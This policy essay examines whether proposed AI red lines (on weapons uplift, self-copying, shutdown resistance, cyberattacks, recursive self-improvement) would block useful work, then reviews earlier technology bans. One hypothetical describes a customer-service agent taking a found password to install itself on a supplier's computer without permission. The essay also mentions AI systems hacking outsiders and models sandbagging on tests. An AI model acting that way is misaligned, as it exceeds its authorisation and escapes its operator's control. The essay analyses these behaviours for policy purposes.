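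Accelerationists can point to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Kahn reports that Anthropic restricted its release for fear that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure, but shared it with some of the companies that write the software the internet depends on. A treaty drafted a few years earlier might well have banned models this good at finding security flaws. The ban would have looked prudent, but it would have denied those companies a tool for fixing their software.

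If nobody yet understands how much AI could add to productivity, though, nobody understands what harm systems that powerful might do either. This ignorance by itself is not an argument for or against a ban.

Some mistakes are permanent, which can favour a ban. In Andreessen's account of markets, a seller whose buyers stay away either learns from it or goes out of business. This correction works only if somebody survives the mistake and the buyers are the people who get hurt. Neither condition holds for a system that escapes human control, whereas states can redraw a misplaced line. Drafting a ban also takes much less knowledge than planning an economy, because the drafter only has to know that one thing is too dangerous, not what everything is worth. The probability of catastrophe has to be large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't have to be known exactly. For ordinary harms, such as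 fraud or a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, the accelerationists have the better case, because people can find and fix the problem.

Trial and error also works badly if nobody has to pay for the damage that errors cause. Milei promised the General Assembly that Argentina would not regulate AI pre-emptively, and he offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Such companies would cover damage only with the assets put into them, which may not be enough for unforeseeable consequences of AI, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). His government is also promoting a bill that would allow companies with no human staff. If a government doesn't stop such a company beforehand or make it pay in full afterwards, it removes most of the pressure to be careful.

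### How a narrow ban could widen

Milei objected that giving governments control over AI innovation meant "granting some people … the power to limit what ...", as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). He said Argentina would keep taking part in international forums but that "we mustn't confuse cooperation with subordination", according to Global Issues' *UN’s ‘sacred covenant has been broken’, Argentina’s Milei tells General Assembly* (2026). In another speech in New York, he said that the West frightens people with the Terminator to subject them to Big Brother, according to Política Argentina's *Milei mezcló a Astroboy y Terminator con cultura oriental y occidental* (2026).

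Milei's remark applies to laboratories as well as governments. A company that builds a system it may not be able to control gives some people the power to endanger what everyone else has created. But he has a point about institutions. Officials who decide whether a system crosses a red line must also examine systems that don't. Once they have the staff and legal powers to do this, they can easily extend the list of red lines.

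According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks warned Trump about the order on AI testing that Trump declined to sign in May 2026. He said that its voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Lawfare also attributes the fear of licensing to parts of the AI industry. The fear was plausible because the president's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had just floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

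The Mythos case partly supports Sacks's argument. Anthropic limited access to the model voluntarily, and the White House then reportedly stopped the company from extending access to more firms. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing. But the government did this without any red line or testing order, so refusing to write rules does not keep officials from gaining the power to restrict access. A written rule might have limited what they could do.

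One way to keep a rule from widening is to state its limits in the text. The order that Trump signed in June states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The clause denies that this order creates the power to impose such a requirement, but it would not stop Congress or a later president from creating it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks praised the order and said that it "expressly forbids" such a regime, which overstates the clause's effect.

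A treaty can do better by listing the prohibited capabilities and requiring every state's consent to any addition, so that no single president could widen the list. Whether this works doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is, so even someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept it as an answer to Sacks. But the answer is only partial, because the clause would limit the number of prohibitions and not the amount of inspection needed to enforce them. The Global Call organisers' plan also already includes licensing, so an accelerationist doesn't need to predict that officials will drift towards it.

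A treaty that is hard to widen is usually also hard to relax. If states ban a capability that later turns out to be harmless and valuable, a single government can block the correction, which strengthens the objection about unforeseeable benefits. Drafters could let each prohibition expire after, say, ten years unless the parties renew it, and still require unanimity for new ones. That would meet both objections, but a single state could then end a prohibition by refusing to renew it, even if the danger had not diminished.

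## Whether useful AI products and research would cross the proposed lines

Supporters of red lines answer worries about lost innovation by saying that the lines are narrow and forbid only a few things, none of which a responsible company or laboratory needs to do. If so, the harm from delay that accelerationists warn about is close to zero, and nobody has to weigh it against the chance of catastrophe. Whether the supporters are right depends on how each line is worded. One way to check is to find the useful product or research that comes closest to a line and see whether the wording also forbids it.

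### Nuclear launch authority

The useful products closest to a ban on giving AI the authority to launch weapons are military. Early-warning software combines satellite and radar data to estimate whether missiles are in flight, and planning software sets out a commander's options. The ban would allow both because neither launches anything. It would also allow other uses of the underlying model, such as summarising X-rays for a hospital.

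The Global Call's example also covers the vaguer category of critical command decisions. If software recommends a strike and an officer has four minutes to agree, it isn't clear which of them made the decision, and a strict reading would rule out some decision aids that armies want. But no medicine or start-up depends on how that question is settled, so the reply that the red lines are narrow holds up here about as well as it could.

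### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Vaccine designers want to know which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system, so that their vaccines still work when the virus changes. Someone building a biological weapon would want the same information. Similarly, doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes researchers using Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that propose and refine hypotheses, to study resistance to antimicrobial drugs. A good explanation of that resistance helps people design new drugs, but it would also help someone trying to make a germ that no drug could treat.

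The Global Call's example forbids deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, "facilitate" covers any system with extensive knowledge of biology. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would instead ban systems with the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Uplift usually means the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from books and a search engine. That is a better measure than "facilitate", but a model that greatly speeds up vaccine design probably has the capacity for uplift too.

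The sponsors' own example shows how close dangerous AI research can be to useful research. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could produce bioweapons. It could, but some viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors have used them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

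A behaviour line would let a model keep its knowledge but require it to refuse weapons work. This would hinder useful research less than removing the knowledge, but it would still block some harmless questions. For example, if ten in a million biology questions came from people planning a weapon, a filter that blocked 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest would turn away about ten thousand harmless questions to stop about ten dangerous ones. (The numbers are invented, but dangerous questions are surely rare.) Developers can reduce the damage through trusted access, in which vetted users get answers that the public doesn't. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of its newest models, describes a programme of this kind called Fairwind. Vaccine laboratories can apply to such a programme, but curious students probably can't.

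So the reply mostly succeeds for a red line that restricts what information an AI system may give to whom, if the drafters make an exception for vetted researchers. But a ban on the ability itself would cover a good deal of medical research.

### An agent that copies itself

Suppose an online shop runs its customer service on an AI agent whose model is installed on the shop's own servers. The operator lets the agent start up to twenty copies of itself on three named machines. On a busy Friday, it starts twelve and closes them in the evening. This is ordinary engineering, since web services have long added copies of their software when traffic rises.

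On Saturday the three servers are full. The agent finds the password to a supplier's computer in an old file, logs in, and installs a copy of itself there. Its only aim is to answer customers. But neither its operator nor the supplier agreed to let it run on that computer, and if the operator switches off the three servers that night, the copy will keep running.

A ban on unauthorised copying clearly distinguishes the two days. An inspector can compare the machines where copies ran with the list of approved machines, and doesn't need to know the agent's reasoning.

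A ban on systems capable of copying themselves does not distinguish between what happened on the two days, because the agent was the same on both. Starting a program on another machine with a password takes much the same skill with or without permission, so the shop broke the ban when it installed the agent.

| What the agent does | Ban on unauthorised copying | Ban on systems able to copy themselves |
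|---|---|---|
| Starts twelve copies on the approved machines | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Installs a copy on the supplier's computer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Never copies itself, though it could | Allowed | Forbidden |

The Global Call's example adds "without explicit human authorisation" to a capability line, but this offers limited help because an agent that can make an approved copy can generally make an unapproved one unless something stops it. Drafters could address this by treating the agent and its safeguards as a single system. If a company keeps passwords away from the agent and its network refuses connections to other machines, the system as a whole can't copy itself without permission, and the company complies by maintaining those safeguards. Inspectors would then have to judge safeguards that the agent may be better than they are at bypassing. The idea also fails for open-weight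 models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the safeguards.

The behaviour line also needs careful wording. If an operator could approve "whatever machines it needs", the rule would be meaningless. The owner of each machine must also agree, because otherwise someone could legally release a worm that spreads through other people's computers. The rule should define copying as installing the model or its program on a new machine, because a looser definition would cover the many agents that now pass parts of a job to further sessions of the same model on the developer's servers. With these changes, a ban on unauthorised copying would have almost no effect on useful products.

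### Resistance to shutdown

Some software ought to resist being switched off. Antivirus programs block malware's attempts to close them, which is part of what customers pay for. The Global Call's example of a red line would not affect these programs, because it forbids developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them, and a computer's owner can still remove the antivirus.

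The word "immediately" is more of a problem, because it could outlaw useful software. If an AI system is balancing a power grid, cutting it off at once could black out a city, so a sensible operator first hands over to a simpler controller. Requiring that systems can be shut down "promptly and safely, by the people responsible" would cover the danger and still allow the grid software. Otherwise, it is hard to think of a product that buyers would want to be unable to turn off. The companies without human staff that Argentina's government hopes to allow might be close to an exception, but even they would comply if a person had the power to stop their systems.

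Research is less likely to cross the proposed lines than it may appear. Scientists who study resistance to shutdown sometimes train a small model to resist so they can learn to recognise the signs. The Global Call's wording concerns whether people can shut a system down, and in a laboratory they can cut the power however the model behaves.

The Sanders-Casar bill is less clear on this point. According to the September press release, the ban itself would cover systems with abilities like subverting shutdown commands. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, instead lists this among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. Under the summary's version, a developer could remove the ability and keep selling the model, but under the press release's version the developer would already have broken the law. An agent that is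 good at managing servers can probably find and disable its own shutdown command, even if it never would, so the press release's version would forbid useful agents. The Global Call's version would still allow them if "immediately" were softened.

### Cyberattack and security testing

Companies pay testers to break into their systems before criminals do. An AI agent doing this work sends much the same commands as a criminal's agent would, and finding a flaw is the first step towards either repairing or exploiting it. Anthropic's Mythos model was both alarming and useful because it could find such flaws.

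A security test is legitimate if the system's owner consents to it, and a red line can include that condition. Sanders and Casar's summary uses the phrase "unauthorized cyberattacks", which excludes tests the owner has approved. The Global Call's example forbids the uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Although this wording mentions a capability, a developer who gives such an agent only to vetted defenders would not cross the line, because that release is controlled. The reply that red lines are narrow therefore succeeds under either wording.

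Consent is not enough, because an agent with permission to attack one network may stray into another. In 2026, the leading companies admitted that their systems had hacked outsiders. A red line on cyberattacks ought to require testers to restrict their agents more tightly, even though this would slow some tests.

The text of the bill seems to go further than its summary. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill also lists the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers as a forbidden trait. An AI agent used by a professional security tester needs that ability.

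### Tests that look for forbidden abilities

Before releasing a powerful model, developers try to find out the worst it could do. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on the model's potential for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another section covers models that notice a test and deliberately do badly, which testers have to rule out before they can trust a reassuring result. The report also has a section on elicitation, which means pushing a model to show the most it can do. Testers give the model better tools and instructions, and sometimes retrain it to stop refusing, so the version they test may be more dangerous than the product on sale.

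A capability line needs such tests to show which models have crossed it. But if possession is an offence, a laboratory that finds the capability in its own model has uncovered its own crime. According to Reason, the Sanders-Casar bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows a listed trait, even inside the company, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A laboratory that decides not to test might therefore count as reckless, but its lawyers would probably still prefer that risk to finding a listed trait.

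The sponsors can't want this, since their own summary says the agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities at every stage. An exemption would solve most of the problem. Under it, a developer that finds a forbidden ability could report it within days, secure the model, and have a fixed period to remove the ability or destroy the model. Without a similar clause, any treaty with a capability line would discourage some of the most useful safety research.

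### AI that writes AI

The last line, on recursive self-improvement, comes closest to what AI companies do every day. AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Much of Google's code is unrelated to building AI models, but its AI laboratory works the same way.

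That laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored unusually high on the laboratory's internal index, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing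 power used to develop the next Gemini models.

The two statements from DeepMind are hard to reconcile unless "recursive self-improvement" has two meanings. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. By that definition, an engineer who asks a chatbot to find a bug in training code is taking part in recursive self-improvement, and a ban would affect nearly every AI company in the world. If the term means AI building better AI with little or no human direction, the 88 percent figure suggests that DeepMind had not achieved it by October.

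Other evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. In early November the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, Reason reports. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the danger is real, that makes a self-improvement line more urgent, but it also means the line would sacrifice more useful work. Experts at a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about whether such use leads to full automation of AI research or merely extends the tools researchers already have. If it merely extends them, the line would sacrifice a lot of ordinary productivity for very little safety.

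Requiring authorisation makes the line on self-copying workable, but not the line on self-improvement. The fear with copying is that an agent gets away from its operator, and the operator's permission is decent evidence that it hasn't. But the operator may be the one who wants self-improvement to go too fast. Google's engineers review what its AI writes, so Google has authorised it, and a company that set out to build a fully self-improving system would authorise that too. If a company's own permission is enough, the Global Call's example is narrow but stops almost nobody. If a government has to give permission, officials would have to examine much of what the leading laboratories do to decide which improvements are "significant".

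Drafters could try to forbid only the complete automation of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as a distinct threshold. It argues that soon after crossing it, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, making progress much faster. This prohibition would not affect current practice, but it would be easy to evade, since a company could pay someone to approve every change without reading it. It would also be hard for outsiders to distinguish a laboratory whose staff direct one change in twenty from one whose staff direct none.

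The reply that red lines are narrow therefore fails for a ban on self-improvement, at least for any ban strong enough to matter. Supporters may still be right to want one, but they have to argue that its benefits outweigh large drawbacks. American politicians have begun to favour such a ban. Representative Ro Khanna announced legislation with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress, Reason reports. Even a bill with few clauses would contain the red line that is hardest to keep narrow.

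### The definition in the Sanders-Casar bill

Casar's existing bill is a good test of how broad a red line can be, because its drafters had to write one as a statute. The bill is domestic, but it would also make it American policy to seek the same ban worldwide. Sanders and Casar's summary defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

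The word "match" matters because it could extend the definition to a product already on sale. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the definition on the day of the bill's introduction as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. When Sanders first announced the legislation on 3 September, OpenAI had already released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, Astra met the "match" standard on the day of the announcement, but might still have fallen short of "exceed".

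Other texts draw the line further out, at superintelligence. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a hostile commentary, quotes the 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence", an appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute with over 30,000 signatures. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises an earlier Senate bill that would set up a programme to assess superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to be catastrophic.

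| Text | How the AI compares with people | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, by its summary | Matches or exceeds them, or is easily modified to | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds them, works alone for long periods, and may modify itself to get around human control | Most domains |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforms them | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
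| Scher and colleagues | Is substantially smarter | All cognitive tasks |

A model that is as good as a competent professional at programming, law, translation and accounting arguably fits the first row but clearly doesn't fit the last. The summary also doesn't specify whether "human" performance means an average person's or an expert's.

The bill's list of warning signs is broader still. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Any language model can write a convincing lie, and it has to when a user wants to play a bluffing game against it. An agent that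 edits its own standing instructions after a mistake has arguably modified its own functions.

Schlangen mainly complains in Reason that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Every capability line does this, as do the rules on explosives, so the objection is weak by itself. Schlangen's better point is that the sponsors have described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first trait. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw models that the leading laboratories have already built. A defence lawyer could answer that "automate the process" means the whole process, which DeepMind's figures suggest no model had done by October. But violations can carry up to 20 years in prison, and few companies would risk their staff's imprisonment by relying on that narrower reading.

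*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban defined by its feared result, such as human extinction, comes too late, and that companies will find ways around vague definitions. It recommends precise thresholds and concrete precursors, like those in nuclear treaties. The Sanders-Casar bill lists precursors, but one of them, "deceive humans", cannot be measured the way an inspector measures uranium enrichment.

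The sponsors want a broad definition because they believe companies are losing control of the models they have now. A definition that excluded those models would miss the danger the sponsors see. A ban that applied only once a system outperformed every person at every task might come too late to enforce. The sponsors also say they are trying to hold AI companies to their promises. According to the press release, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, and none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill.

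These arguments support accepting a broad ban despite its drawbacks, but they don't make the ban narrow. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. His bill would allow a small model that reads X-rays. But a general model that designs drugs, writes its own analysis code and has enough knowledge of virology to be useful would probably have at least one forbidden trait.

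### Proposals that promise to keep today's AI

Scher and colleagues say their proposal would stop dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". It mainly limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetical operations that chips perform. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could train freely below that range.

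This limit is clear, because engineers can calculate the number of operations before training starts. It also literally keeps the promise, since people could go on using the models they have, but many replacements would exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit, though neither was the best model of its day. The limit would also apply equally to chatbots and protein models, so medical researchers who needed a large training run would depend on exceptions.

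Better algorithms could produce more capable models from the permitted computation, and Scher and colleagues expect such improvements before any agreement takes effect. Once in effect, the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. They call these restrictions "narrowly targeted" at work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Yet a method that trains any model with less computation also brings superintelligence closer, so it is unclear how much general research on efficiency would remain legal. They acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, but they think this worthwhile because they consider the alternative much worse.

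Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a more optimistic reason to think a ban could spare ordinary AI. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" and separate from the rest of a state's economy, and that inspections have worked in the past under those conditions. Their argument concerns a large state effort to gain a decisive military advantage through a sudden leap in capability. They acknowledge that AI that spread gradually through the economy would be a different case.

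Company practice in 2026 looks more like the gradual case. Google's engineers use Gemini models to write code, and Gemini agents help to develop the next Gemini. A company that reached superintelligence this way would have used the same staff, chips and software that produced its civilian products. A secret military programme might still stand out, but a ban that caught only such programmes would miss the laboratories that supporters of red lines worry about most.

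Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. This works well for customer service and most other civilian uses but badly for automated research, because an agent that designs the next model is itself an existing model being run. To tell a data centre full of research agents from one full of customer-service agents, an inspector would have to find out what the agents were working on.

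## What happened to innovation after earlier technology bans

When a red line forbids useful work, society may lose less than that work was worth, because the people who did it will move on to something else. An engineer barred from building one kind of AI system can build another. Governments have restricted promising technologies before, and what researchers did next gives some idea of how much of the lost value their new work can replace.

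In 1932 John Hicks argued that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. High wages, for instance, encourage the invention of labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation, and later work on "directed technical change" extended the idea to market size and regulation. A rule that makes one method costly or illegal should therefore push research towards other methods. Under the more optimistic Porter hypothesis, environmental rules sometimes prompt inventions that save or earn firms more than the rules cost them.

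A change in the direction of invention is much easier to see than a change in the total. Suppose a ban moves a hundred chemists from a project that would have produced fifty useful inventions to one that produces thirty. Patents in the second field rise from zero to thirty, but there are twenty fewer inventions overall. People who worry that red lines would hobble innovation are worried about that loss. More patents on substitutes don't answer their objection unless the substitutes are about as good as what the ban ruled out.

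Legislators also don't get to choose the new direction innovation takes. The United States and Europe both tightened pesticide rules from the 1970s. European companies responded by developing pesticides that did less environmental damage, while American biotechnology firms developed new plant varieties, according to *Normative Criteria and Their Inclusion in a Regulatory Framework*, a review of rules for gene-edited plants. The American government was also spending far more on the life sciences, which gave its companies another field to move into.

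### The Montreal Protocol and its substitutes

The best-studied case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs might break down the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the treaty, rich countries agreed to halve their CFC use by 1998, and in 1990 and 1992 the parties replaced that target with a complete ban. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a decade, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent.

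The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested whether the treaty caused the search for replacements or governments signed because industry had already found them (Dugoua 2025, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Review of Economics and Statistics). The figures here are from Dugoua (2023), the manuscript dated three days before the journal accepted the article.

Dugoua studied 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. All are close relatives of CFCs with fewer chlorine atoms or none. Dugoua used a program to search American patents and a large scientific publisher's journals for every name these molecules go by, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The yearly numbers were low and flat before 1987, then climbed steeply.

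That rise alone doesn't prove much, since chemists might have been publishing more about everything. Dugoua therefore needed chemicals that the treaty did not affect, and used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses them in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. From this group Dugoua picked the 28 whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

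effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before)

The result is trustworthy if the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the treaty. The flat, matching trends before 1987 make this plausible, though they can't prove it.

One weakness of the first method is that it counts some patents several times, because about 40 percent of them name more than one of the molecules. Dugoua's second method, synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as one group and counts each document once. It compares them with a weighted average of thirty of the pollutants, with the weights chosen to match the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the treaty. As a check, Dugoua repeated the analysis for each pollutant as if the treaty had affected it in the same way, and the effect estimated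 for the substitutes was larger than most of the effects estimated for the pollutants.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 for each substitute (almost 400 percent more) | 13 for each substitute (576 percent more) |
| Synthetic control | 84 for all 14 together (about 135 percent more) | 49 for all 14 together (about 177 percent more) |

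The lower figures are safer because they avoid the double counting. Both methods show a clear rise in the number of patents by 1989, two years after the signing.

More than twice as many patents is a large response, but firms were also under heavy pressure. A 1983 study estimated that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. Using that estimate, Dugoua calculates that each 1 percent rise in price brought 0.14 to 0.27 percent more patents, roughly the same as inventors' response to energy prices.

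### Whether firms already had the answers

Dugoua's patent data suggest that the Montreal Protocol prompted new research on substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. Many people believe instead that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were readily available, in which case it redirected very little research, and AI red lines could not be counted on to redirect research either. Several firms were working on the same molecules, so a company with a finished invention would have had to patent it quickly once the treaty created a market, or risk losing it to a competitor. If firms had been holding back finished inventions, the number of patents should have jumped within months of the treaty's signing in September 1987. Monthly patent counts climbed gradually instead. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and it is unlikely that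 nearly five hundred newcomers had all been holding back inventions.

The test is less conclusive for DuPont, the market leader. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont had identified the leading substitute by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company also applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives just before and after the signing. In Dugoua's data, DuPont and its rival Allied filed some patents in the first weeks that other inventors later cited heavily. Those two companies probably had a head start, and DuPont had commercial reasons to welcome the treaty.

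Chemists had known the substitute molecules on paper for decades, but they still had to find out whether the molecules were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign the equipment that would use them. Manufacturers had dropped their research on substitutes around 1981, when they estimated that the replacements would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The treaty gave companies a reason to pay for the remaining work, which they had lacked until then.

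Consumer pressure was probably not the main cause of the rise in patents on CFC substitutes. Public alarm may have contributed, since scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and firmly tied it to CFCs in March 1988. But Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes with purely industrial uses that consumers never see, such as precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply.

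The study is strong evidence that a treaty can change the direction of invention, but it provides little evidence about the total amount. The American patent office granted about 100,000 patents a year in this period, so 84 more on CFC substitutes would hardly affect the total even if all of them were additional. Three quarters of the organisations that patented work on substitutes never patented anything on the control chemicals, so it is unlikely that the increase came from diverting research on those chemicals. However, we don't know what the chemists who worked on substitutes would have invented otherwise.

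### Stem cells and the 2001 funding limits

The ozone treaty applied to almost every country, whereas the United States restricted research on human embryonic stem cells on its own. These cells can develop into any tissue of the body, but obtaining them has meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still develop new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from anything the federal government paid for.

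Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of the 2001 US limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research by tracing which later papers cited the field's founding articles. For comparison they used RNA interference, a way of silencing genes discovered at about the same time and not subject to the policy. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities found other funding, and some Americans worked with scientists abroad.

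Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because both found an early dip, which lasted two or three years and nearly disappears in the totals for a decade. They also measured different things, since a count of papers includes new lines of work that don't build on the founding articles. Research on deriving new cell lines, which the policy targeted most directly, did decline.

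The figures for other countries are less reassuring. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, whose laws or customs restricted research on embryonic stem cells more tightly. These countries produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Their scientists may have shared the public's misgivings, so the laws may not explain the whole gap. The shortfall is still much bigger than the American one, and most of these countries outlawed the research rather than just withholding money.

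American scientists recovered largely by working around the policy. State governments supplied $250 million for the field in 2007, and almost 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly in countries with permissive rules. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. This supports the American argument that a country which restricts itself helps its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about a red line that every country obeys, because there would be no permissive country to collaborate with, and the research might not happen at all.

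Even temporary restrictions can make people leave a field. After a later, brief ban on federal funding, 50 of 370 stem-cell researchers surveyed said they were delaying embryonic work and 34 said they were shifting away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. These shares are fairly small, and researchers who felt affected were perhaps more likely to reply.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

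The best historical evidence for the innovation objection comes from European farming. In June 1999 environment ministers from several European Union countries agreed to block new approvals of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were ready. They blocked sales, and field trials remained legal. Yet the number of trials that companies and institutes notified fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, to just 61, as Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found in the official database. American trials were increasing over the same period. (The American and European figures aren't directly comparable, because American rules required a notification every year while one European notification covered 2.6 years on average.)

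A ban on sales would plausibly discourage research, because a company that doubts it will ever sell a seed has little reason to pay for field trials. These trials are one of the expensive stages in developing a new crop, which takes eight to twelve years.

The moratorium doesn't explain the whole decline. Lheureux and Menrad only describe the trend, without a control group like Dugoua's, and many Europeans didn't want to eat these crops whatever the law said. In a European Commission study, about 22 percent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as the main reason for cancelling projects, while others cited public hostility or doubts about the market, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, finds that European patent filings on plant biotechnology began to grow more slowly than American ones in 1995, four years before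 the moratorium. It says the slowdown can't be conclusively blamed on the moratorium without further research.

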